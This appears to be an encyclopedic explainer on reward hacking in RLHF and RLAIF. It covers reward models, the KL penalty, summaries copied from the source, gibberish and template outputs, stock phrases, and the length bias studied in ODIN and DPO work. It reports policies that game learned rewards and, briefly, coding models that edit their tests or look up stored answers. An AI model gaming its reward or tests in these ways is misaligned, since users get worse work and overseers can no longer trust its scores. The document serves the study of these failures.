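# Reward hacking in RLHF and RLAIF: how language models learned to exploit learned reward models

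## Background: training a language model against a learned score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices and gives each output a score, and developers then train the language model to raise that score. The method became widely known with OpenAI's ChatGPT, and developers still use it, alongside newer methods, to turn a model that continues text into an assistant. It is vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the language model learns to write text that scores well but that people find bad, such as padding, flattery, or even gibberish.

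### Why the score has to be learned

Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase its reward, a number that scores each thing it does. In a video game, the reward can be the points on the screen. For most of what people want from a language model, nobody can write a formula for the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task will often produce behavior that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. Yet anyone can see whether a table is clean. Using only judgments of this kind, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback.

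Text presents the same difficulty. Researchers on summarization long relied on ROUGE, a formula that measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) called ROUGE a rough proxy for quality and cited earlier findings that it correlates poorly with human judgment. Training a model to imitate human-written summaries has a different defect, because the objective is to make the human text more probable and doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym.

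Training produces too many outputs for people to score them all. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained their language model on two million sampled outputs per run, but collected only 5,000 human comparisons for their simplest tasks and 60,000 for summarization. A model fitted to those comparisons scored the outputs.

### The training loop

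*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the method that became standard for general assistants. It produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a range of prompts (users' requests), and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 to imitate them. Reinforcement learning starts from the resulting model, called the reference model, and researchers later compare the outcome with it.

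1. *Sample outputs.* The current model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. *Collect comparisons.* Labelers say which answer they prefer. For InstructGPT they ranked between 4 and 9 answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt.
3. *Fit the reward model.* This model learns to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher number.
4. *Train the policy.* "Policy" is the term for the language model in training. It answers a further set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person takes part in this step.
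5. *Repeat or stop.* Researchers either collect new comparisons on the changed policy's outputs and go round again, or keep what they have.

Labelers compare answers instead of rating them because people struggle to give consistent, fine-grained ratings. Ziegler and colleagues found this in early experiments, while tests on synthetic tasks showed comparisons to be almost as useful as ratings. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the same reason. Comparisons are still noisy, though. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even a perfect copy of one labeler would often disagree with another.

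A reward model learns from the outputs of one policy and then scores those of another, a form of distribution shift, so it matters whether developers retrain it as the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues tested both options. In the "online" version they retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was changing, and in the "offline" version they trained it once, on the original model's outputs. Labelers preferred the online policy's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time, but the two versions did about equally well on simple style tasks. Online collection is harder to run. Stiennon and colleagues moved to collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining between them, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

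### The pairwise loss

A reward model is usually a language model with one part exchanged. A language model's last layer outputs probabilities for the next token, a word or piece of a word. In a reward model, a layer that outputs a single number takes its place. Write r(x, y) for the number it gives to output y on prompt x. To get from numbers to a prediction about what a person will choose, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

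P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to lower the following loss, averaged over all the human comparisons:

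loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the answer the labeler chose and y_l is the one they rejected. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Each adjustment raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score, with the strongest push where the prediction was most wrong.

This loss determines only the differences between scores. Scores of 2 and 1 fit a comparison exactly as well as scores of 102 and 101, so the zero point is arbitrary and researchers must choose it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead set the starting policy's average score to zero. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, the loss also doesn't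 determine how scores on one prompt compare with scores on another. A high score therefore means only that the reward model ranks an answer above some alternative to the same prompt, and the answer may not be good.

### The penalized reward

Most RLHF systems do not train the policy on r alone. They subtract a charge for moving away from the reference model. In the notation of Ziegler and colleagues, the policy trains to raise

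R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y the output and r(x, y) the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy writes y in answer to x, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the reference model does. The logarithm is the natural one, and β is a number the researchers choose to set the size of the charge. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm equals the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of the policy from the reference model. This measure is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as they part. Its unit is the nat. The charge as a whole goes by the name of KL penalty.

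When β = 0.1, an answer with a lower score can have a higher R. Suppose one answer to a prompt scores 2, and the policy is 8 times as likely to write it as the reference model is. The logarithm of 8 is about 2.1, so the penalty is 0.21 and R is 1.79. Another answer to the same prompt scores 3, but the policy is 485 million times as likely to write it. The logarithm of that ratio is 20, so the penalty is 2 and R is 1. With β = 0.01, the penalties shrink to 0.02 and 0.2, and the second answer has the higher R, 2.8 against 1.98. Modest changes in token probabilities can produce a ratio as large as 485 million. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a text of 50 tokens reaches that ratio when each token becomes about one and a half times as likely.

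According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty for diverging from the reference model discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps outputs close to the text the reward model saw in training. Ziegler and colleagues add a third purpose, specific to their style tasks. Their labelers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive, so the reward left out coherence and relevance, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they tested the method on an artificial reward for which they could calculate the best possible policy exactly, allowing more divergence led to higher reward and less natural text.

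Practitioners choose β by trial and error. Two runs with the same β can end with quite different divergences from the reference model, so in some experiments Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training, raising it when the divergence exceeded a target and lowering it when the divergence fell short.

### Best-of-n, PPO and GRPO

The simplest way to use a reward model's scores is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the policy. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The output still diverges from what the model would ordinarily write, and Gao and colleagues use an exact formula for this divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n. It grows slowly, from 1.8 nats for n = 16 to 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes best-of-n from rejection sampling, in which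 developers then train the model on the highest-scoring answers, but other writers use the two names interchangeably.

InstructGPT and OpenAI's earlier work on summaries used proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO makes an answer's tokens more likely when the answer is better than expected and less likely when it is worse. Another model, the value function, provides the expectation by predicting the reward from the text so far. PPO also limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved a set proportion in the desired direction, often 20%, relative to the policy that wrote the batch, that token stops contributing to the update. Many small updates can still move the policy far from its starting point, so the KL penalty is used to restrain the total change.

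Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced by the Chinese company DeepSeek, does not use a value function. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.9, so the answers receive −1.1, −0.5, 0 and +1.6. Training makes the last answer more likely and the first two less likely. Adding a constant to all four scores would not change these results, which suits a reward model whose zero point is arbitrary. But training also makes the best of four poor answers more likely. Lambert explains that GRPO usually needs many more samples per prompt than PPO because it evaluates each answer only by comparing it with the rest of the group.

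### Human feedback, AI feedback and LLM judges

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, an AI model compares answers in place of human labelers. The earliest documented large-scale version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. In Lambert's account, a language model receives a prompt, two answers, and principles from a human-written list, and it picks the answer that better fits the principles. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices and use it to train the policy, just as they would with human comparisons.

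Developers can also replace the separate reward model with an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs according to instructions. The judge may be instructed to choose between two answers or to grade a single one. From late 2024, many developers began supplying rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for each prompt, so that a judge could grade work that has no single correct answer. A trained reward model's standard consists of regularities learned from thousands of comparisons, so changing it requires collecting data and training again. A prompted judge's standard comes partly from written instructions that anyone can read and edit, and partly from tendencies from the judge's own training. Some developers combine the two approaches by training a language model specifically to judge.

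The appeal of AI feedback is that it costs less than human feedback. But as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the policy trains toward one model's approximation of human values, and the reward takes on that model's blind spots and biases about language.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and the gap between them

Reward models and LLM judges both supply a proxy reward, the score that the policy is trained to raise. The gold reward is the standard that the proxy should track. Depending on the task, it may be people's considered judgment or a correct answer. In experiments, it may also be a stronger model that stands in for either. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labelers because collecting enough human labels to trace the effect would have been too expensive.

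Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not improve, or that damage, what the proxy was meant to measure. Some researchers reserve the term for cases where the gold reward falls, while the wider definition also includes tricks that raise the score without changing quality. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. It typically follows a period in which both rise, so a policy can improve before it gets worse. Gao and colleagues trace the pattern to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

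A language model can earn a high score by unwanted means even when the reward model is not at fault. Early summarization models trained by Ziegler and colleagues copied whole sentences from the source text, and the labelers liked the results. The reward model tracked the labelers' choices well enough, but those choices were a poor guide to what the researchers wanted. Whether such a case counts as reward hacking depends on whose judgment serves as the gold reward.

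Two related problems are also called reward hacking but have different causes. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and the agent circled through the same three targets for points and never finished the race, because of a flaw in a scoring rule that people had written by hand. More recently, models that write software have edited the tests meant to check their work, or looked up stored answers. Wang and colleagues classify such tampering with tests and tools separately from exploits of weaknesses in a reward model or judge. The distinction depends on the kind of grader, not the subject of the task. A program that checks whether a mathematical answer equals 42 applies a fixed rule, while an LLM judge that decides whether the same answer is correct uses learned judgment. A programmer can rewrite a faulty rule or lock a test file, but a reward model has no single line to correct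 because its standard is spread over billions of numerical weights.

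## Early examples: copied sentences, gibberish and stock phrases

Reward models failed in video games before they failed in text. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari games without showing them the score, using a reward model that learned from comparisons between clips one or two seconds long. In some runs, a computer program made the comparisons instead of people and preferred whichever clip earned more points in the game, so the labels contained no human error. Normally the reward model kept learning from new clips as the agent improved. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agents did poorly and sometimes behaved strangely.

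In Pong, a table-tennis game, a player scores when the opponent misses the ball. Some agents in these runs learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and they kept up endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues explain that the situations an agent meets change as it learns, so a reward model trained on early play captures only part of the true reward. Agents new to Pong miss most balls, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won.

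The problem persisted with better-trained reward models. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added recordings of an expert player to the comparisons for nine games. They took the reward model from the most successful run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed. When fresh comparisons arrived during training, the researchers saw only temporary drops of this kind.

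Ibarz and colleagues also found a failure caused by their contractors' feedback. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, presumably to encourage it. The reward model learned this preference, which created what the researchers call "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behavior.

All these failures were easy to detect because the researchers could compare the predicted reward with the Atari game's own score, but a summary has no such score.

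### Copied sentences

The summarization experiments of Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-2, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2019. The texts were news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, named after the tag ("too long; didn't read") that Reddit users put before a summary of their own post. For each source, labelers made 60,000 comparisons, picking the best of four summaries each time, and the main policy was trained against a reward model fitted to these choices. Labelers had instructions to look for useful summaries that accurately stated the important points, and to mark down information that did not appear in the text, but they had no instructions about copying.

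The policy learned to copy sentences from the texts it was summarizing. On Reddit posts, 71% of its sentences appeared word for word in the original, and on news articles 98% did. The table below shows these shares alongside a small accuracy check, in which the researchers themselves read summaries of 30 Reddit posts and 30 news articles and counted those that made only supported statements. OpenAI reported both sets of figures from its own experiments in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

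| Who or what wrote the summaries | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1% | 3% | not checked | not checked |
| GPT-2 before training | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on human feedback | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| The imitating model, then trained on human feedback | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

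The policy began its summary with the first three words of the source for 28% of Reddit posts and 78% of news articles. The figure was only 0.2% for posts that opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "okay", and 1.4% for articles that opened with a label and a colon. Ziegler and colleagues call their models "smart copiers" because they skipped openings that carried no information. The researchers do not attribute this to the reward model, because GPT-2 already skipped such openings before the training.

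For each pair of systems, the researchers had three labelers vote on which summary was better for each of 1,024 texts. The policy beat summaries written by people on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. It also beat the model trained to imitate human summaries, by 97% to 3% on Reddit and 80% to 20% on news. But even after reinforcement learning and 60,000 comparisons, it lost to a program that simply copied the first three sentences of the text, by 45% to 55% on Reddit and 40% to 60% on news.

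The researchers called the policy's victory over human writers "worrisome" and went on to measure how much it copied. ROUGE, the usual automatic check, would not have revealed the copying. On news articles, the three-sentence rule had an average ROUGE score of 31.6, slightly above the 31.1 of the model trained on human summaries. Collecting more votes would not have helped either, because the labelers who judged the final summaries came from the same contractor and followed the same instructions as those who had supplied the training data. Any bad habit in the training labels was therefore likely to return in the evaluation. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge this and print sample outputs so that readers can judge.

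"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" offers two explanations for the result. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, which would make it a dull but legitimate solution. GPT-2 copied occasionally before training, its copied sentences were usually true, and labelers who had been told to penalize inaccuracy chose them. The accuracy figures fit this explanation well, since the models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged sentences into claims that the text did not support.

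The other explanation is that labelers were checking for copying instead of judging quality. Accuracy alone does not explain why they preferred copied sentences to human summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Labelers wanted to work quickly, and it is quick to check whether a summary's sentences appear in the source. OpenAI described the suspected rule as "if the summary copies, then select it." The researchers did not notice the habit in time because labels arrived continuously during training, which made quality control harder.

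Some of the human summaries were poor. One Reddit user summarized their own long post about a musician's work as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The policy's summary copied four sentences from the post almost exactly, but it was at least informative. Stiennon and colleagues, who continued the work at OpenAI, found more evidence that labelers had good reason to prefer copied sentences in news summaries. Their own labelers, whom they had trained closely, also preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human summary. The researchers checked these ratings by hand and generally agreed with them.

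On Reddit posts, however, simple copying did poorly with the new labelers, whereas the 2019 labelers had preferred the first three sentences to the human summary 97% of the time. This supports the suspicion of a shortcut, but the comparison is not clean because Stiennon and colleagues had also filtered the Reddit data. They kept only posts whose human summary was between 24 and 48 tokens long, which would have excluded the post about Emma.

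The researchers changed the labeling process in response to the copying result. They gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and kept measuring how often labelers agreed with researchers. They also started reinforcement learning from a model that imitated human summaries. In the 2019 experiments, starting from such a model had already reduced copying to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news, but labelers preferred the policy that copied, by 80% to 20% on Reddit and 74% to 26% on news.

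### Gibberish without the KL penalty

The policies that learned to copy were trained with the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues also showed what happens without it. The task was to continue a passage from a novel in a cheerful tone. In this experiment, the reward came from a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to estimate whether a text was positive or negative, with no human comparisons involved.

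Given the start of a sentence about a woman's love for a man, the policy continued with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" It wrote the same words after a line of dialogue about someone's clothes and after a question about a plane that had exploded. The researchers then added an entropy bonus, an extra reward for unpredictable word choices. This made the outputs differ slightly from one another, but they were still gibberish, with fragments such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

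Both policies reached an average score of about 8, which is equivalent to the classifier rating a text 99.97% likely to be positive. With the penalty in force, training against the same classifier produced readable text. One continuation called a man "a real hero to the people in town" and then called him a real hero again. Labelers still preferred a policy trained on 5,000 human comparisons in 77% of cases, so even with the penalty, the classifier remained a rather poor guide to what people found cheerful.

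A programming mistake showed the same limit of the penalty more dramatically. While reorganizing their code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so that the policy trained to lower the score it should have raised. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually produce incoherent text. Reversing the whole penalized reward turns the charge for leaving the reference model into a bonus, and the policy then has every reason to drift into nonsense. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the two reversals evidently cancelled out. In the notation used earlier, the policy was in effect raising

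−r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

which asks for the worst possible text that still reads naturally. The instructions had told labelers to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative and never to choose them. The policy quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when it had finished. They suggested giving labelers something like Toyota's Andon cord, with which any worker can halt the production line.

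In this episode, the reward model correctly predicted which text people would reject, but the code then trained the policy to produce that text, so it is not reward hacking in the usual sense. It is a useful example because the output was fluent. GPT-2 could already write explicit text, so a policy could write it all the time and still produce natural language.

### One template for every post

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues deliberately overtrained against an early version of their reward model for Reddit summaries. They trained several policies with penalties of different strengths and asked labelers to compare the outputs with human summaries. The summaries improved with light training but were ruined by heavy training. The published samples come from a policy about 250 nats from the reference model. Because summaries in this task had to be shorter than 48 tokens, a typical token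 was at least 180 times as likely under that policy as under the reference model.

One user complained that his landlord would not repair a broken fridge. The policy's summary began, "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It then said this was "negatively effecting" the lease, "both financially and relationally thoghtwise", included an obscene demand for change, and ended with "pls halp".

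The other samples follow the same pattern, whatever the post was about. The summaries of posts by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, a worker whose replacement watched Netflix all day, and someone tired of questions about old scars all contain the same three question marks, the phrase "negatively effecting", the same swear word and a closing plea. The misspelling "postponees" appears in four of the samples.

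Stiennon and colleagues describe the outputs as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but say they still reflect the rough gist of the post, unlike the gibberish of 2019, which had no connection with the prompt. The template covers most of what a summary of such a post should include: who is causing the trouble, what the writer has tried, what harm it does, and what help the writer wants. When the facts did not fit the template, the policy seems to have changed them. One man's own summary described his girlfriend as secretive about her social media accounts, but in the policy's version she is "obsessively snooping through personal stuff".

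The reward model had not been trained on text like this. Its training comparisons used summaries written by people and by models that had been altered much less, so it had not learned to give a misspelled plea for help a lower score.

### Stock phrases in early chat models

By 2022 the public could use language models trained on human feedback, and users noticed a milder form of repetition. The forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022) compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was adapted to follow instructions, with davinci, an older model trained only to continue text. When asked whether bugs are real, davinci gave a different kind of answer each time. Text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there is "no one answer to this question" and that individuals must decide for themselves. It often gave the next token of this reply a probability above 99%.

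The stock phrases were hard to get rid of. When the author changed words in the middle of an answer and had the model continue, it usually accommodated the change and then returned to its usual ending, sometimes word for word. Making the sampling slightly more random had little effect, and making it much more random produced incoherent text, with no setting in between that gave varied but sensible answers. The model also favored particular answers on tasks where no labeler is likely to have had a preference. Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97, while davinci's choices were fairly even, with a slight preference for 42.

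These observations are weak evidence about reward hacking, though. The author originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, but later learned from several sources that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF, and added a prominent correction. OpenAI had said only that the model used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method. Stock phrases can therefore arise in a model that was not trained against a reward model. The author still attributes the Reddit template of Stiennon and colleagues to RLHF.

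ChatGPT, which did go through RLHF, had similar habits. When researchers collected 1,008 jokes from it in 2023, over 90% were the same 25 jokes. Other researchers asked successive GPT models for poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who wrote without rhyme or regular stanzas. Most of the poems had rhymed four-line stanzas. Even with 17 of Whitman's poems in the prompt, only about a quarter of the results departed from that form. A plausible explanation is that labelers preferred rhymed poems because rhyme is easier to recognize than good free verse. Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the reward model to test this.

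RLHF does give a policy a reason to repeat itself, even if every comparison is sound. A reward model scores one output at a time, and its score for a joke does not fall when the policy has told the same joke to a thousand other users. Ziegler and colleagues give the formula for the policy that would do best under the penalized reward:

π_best(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to tell either of two jokes, and the reward model scores one of them 0.3 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means people would prefer that joke only 57% of the time. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, the best policy tells it about 20 times as often as the other. With β = 0.03, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit summaries, it does so about 22,000 times as often. Actual training usually stops short of this optimum but pushes in the same direction, toward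 repetition that a user who hears the joke once would not notice.

### Fluent shortcuts and broken text

The copied sentences, noncommittal answers and favorite jokes are fluent shortcuts. Each output is acceptable by itself, and some are better than what a model that attempted more would have written. A reader can see the fault only by looking at many outputs together or comparing them with the source. The endless rallies in Pong are similar, since each shot is competent play.

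Training without a KL penalty produced broken text that a reader would reject at a glance. It scored well only because the classifier had never seen anything similar. The Reddit template is a related example, although it kept some meaning and recurred as persistently as any stock phrase.

New comparisons can teach the reward model to reject broken text, because people will choose ordinary text over it. But new comparisons from the same labelers under the same instructions won't remove a shortcut that those labelers reward. A KL penalty also works better against broken text, because the reference model almost never writes it and the penalty is therefore large. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty throughout the runs that produced the copying, but GPT-2 already copied a sentence now and then, so the policy could copy nearly all the time and incur only a small penalty.

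## Repetition and padding

Padding makes an answer longer without making it more useful, and repetition is its simplest form. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common kind of reward hacking. Padding is easier to study than most such behaviors because a program can count the tokens in thousands of answers, even though a reader may not notice padding in a single one.

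### Why longer answers score higher

Preference data lean toward longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested a rule that always picks the longer answer against the recorded preferences in three public datasets. The rule agrees 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, where people chose between answers to general questions. It agrees 59.6% of the time on Stack, where the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange. On RLCD, the figure is 63.1%. A language model wrote both answers in each RLCD pair, one under a prompt for helpful text and one under a prompt for unhelpful text, and no person chose between them. The same rule agrees 66% of the time on the test conversations in *ODIN* (2024), a study of length in reward models by researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland.

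The reasons for this preference for longer answers are less certain. Wang and colleagues suggest that raters find complex answers hard to evaluate and take length as a sign of thoroughness. That may be true of human raters, but the same preference appears in RLCD, which uses none. Some longer answers are also better.

Reward models depend on length much more than would be expected from the preference for longer answers in their training data. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and score, where 1 means the score rises linearly with length. The correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. WebGPT had the strongest correlation even though its data favors longer answers the least. It was also the hardest dataset to learn, since its reward model picked the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time, compared with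 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD.

To find out why, Singhal and colleagues followed individual training pairs over several passes through the data and recorded the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers. On most pairs the gap stayed close to zero. When the reward model became confident, it mostly favored the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred. They conclude that reward models may rely too heavily on a small number of easy pairs in which length alone predicts the preferred answer.

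Balancing the data did not reliably solve the problem. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation remained at 0.62.

The preference for length also depends on what the comparisons are about. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, its scores fell slightly with length (a correlation of about −0.3), and a policy trained against it did not write longer answers. They note that a short reply, such as a refusal, is often harmless.

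A toy case with invented numbers shows how a modest preference for length can overwhelm quality. Suppose a reward model computes

score = 0.8 × quality + 0.004 × tokens

If a reward model adds 0.8 for each point of quality and 0.8 for every 200 tokens, a 200-token answer of quality 2 scores 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4. A repetitive 600-token answer of quality 1 scores 0.8 + 2.4 = 3.2, so the worse answer scores higher. When the answers in the training pairs differ by only about 50 tokens, length adds just 0.2 to the gap between their scores and does little harm. It does more harm when a policy can add hundreds of tokens, which is usually easier than improving the answer.

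### Why a policy repeats itself

The toy case explains why a policy would write more, but not why it would repeat itself. The explanations for repetition are all plausible but mostly conjecture.

The pairwise loss does not require a reward model to count each point only once. If the model has learned to give a higher score to text that mentions a relevant fact or offers reassurance, repeating the fact or reassurance may raise the score further. A survey by Wang and colleagues describes related behavior in process reward models, which score a chain of reasoning step by step. These models gave higher scores to longer steps even when the logic was the same. The survey also describes reasoning models that repeat thoughts or correct themselves needlessly, apparently because such text resembles careful work.

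Language models also fall into loops easily, because a phrase that has appeared twice becomes more likely to appear a third time. A policy will therefore produce some repetition by chance, and training can reinforce it if it scores well. When sampling text, developers often suppress loops by lowering the probability of tokens the model has already used. Singhal and colleagues did this in their evaluations, so the extra length they found probably comes more from added sentences than from loops.

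Finally, a reward model's training data may contain few loops that people rejected, just as the data for OpenAI's early reward model for summaries contained nothing like the misspelled Reddit template. This is an inference from how developers gather the data, not from a count of the loops in it.

### How much of the gain from RLHF was length

Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train policies on all three datasets, starting from 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama model. The table shows the results. To measure win rates, a panel of language models, used in place of human raters, compared each system's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts. A win rate of 50% therefore means no improvement.

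| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight samples, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

To calculate how much of the gain was not due to length, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward within each group before and after training. If the policy had learned to write better answers of the same length, the reward would have risen within the groups. On WebGPT it hardly did, and 98% of the gain came from answers getting longer. Stack showed the largest improvement within groups, perhaps because its answers were already close to the maximum length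 before training.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

reward = 1 − |tokens / L − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens, with L set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Policies trained on this formula did about as well as those trained on human preferences, upvotes or synthetic comparisons.

The panel may favor longer answers, but this does not fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight untrained samples gave 141 tokens and won 48%. RLCD showed the same pattern. When the researchers removed the KL penalty, the length-only policy wrote longer answers on both datasets but won less often. They suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the policy had to reach the target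 length with more descriptive writing. Training for length can therefore improve answers somewhat, even though the reward does not measure quality.

Changes to PPO reduced the growth in length but never eliminated it. Tripling the weight of the KL penalty shortened WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but the panel then preferred the standard policy, by 55% to 45%. A direct penalty on length kept the reward from rising on two of the three datasets. The best result came from changing the data. On Stack, answers from a policy trained against the reward model fitted to balanced pairs averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and beat the standard policy's answers 57% of the time, but on RLCD, balancing made the policy worse.

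### A separate output for length

*ODIN* removes length from the reward while keeping all the comparisons. Its reward model has two final layers, or heads, each of which outputs a number. One is meant to measure quality and the other length. During training, the model adds the two numbers together and fits the sum to people's choices with the usual pairwise loss. A further loss separates the heads:

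length loss = |correlation(quality head, tokens)| − correlation(length head, tokens)

Lowering this loss pushes the quality head's correlation with length toward 0 and the length head's toward 1. Another term keeps the heads from relying on the same internal features. Reinforcement learning then discards the length head and uses only the quality head. In the toy case above, the better answer would then score 1.6 and the other 0.8.

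The method nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length, with little loss of accuracy. On OpenAssistant, a set of conversations rated by volunteers, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The reward model agreed with people's choices 69.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary one.

However, the quality head still tended to score longer answers higher. It matched people's preferences in 82.4% of pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but in only 45.4% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. The ordinary reward model's figures were 86.8% and 39.3%. Since people chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs, these figures imply that the quality head scored it higher in about 73% of pairs and the ordinary model in about 78%. A likely reason is that *ODIN* measures correlation across answers to many different prompts, so longer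 answers to the same prompt can still tend to score higher. The head may also reward detail, which makes answers longer.

GPT-4 rated policies trained on the quality head higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward model at any average length above about 210 tokens, even when the ordinary model was combined with a length penalty and a cap on the reward. Eight college students also preferred the quality-head policies when they compared policies of similar average length, and the difference grew as answers got longer. The study used one small model and one dataset, and the researchers left other kinds of reward hacking to future work.

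### Length without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model. It uses the pairwise loss, but replaces the score r(x, y) with

β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

This score is the same quantity that the KL penalty subtracts in RLHF. Training therefore makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, and if the preferred answers are usually longer, the policy can learn directly to write longer answers.

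DPO raised the average output length on all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. These increases are smaller than those from PPO, but they show that removing the separate reward model does not remove the length bias.

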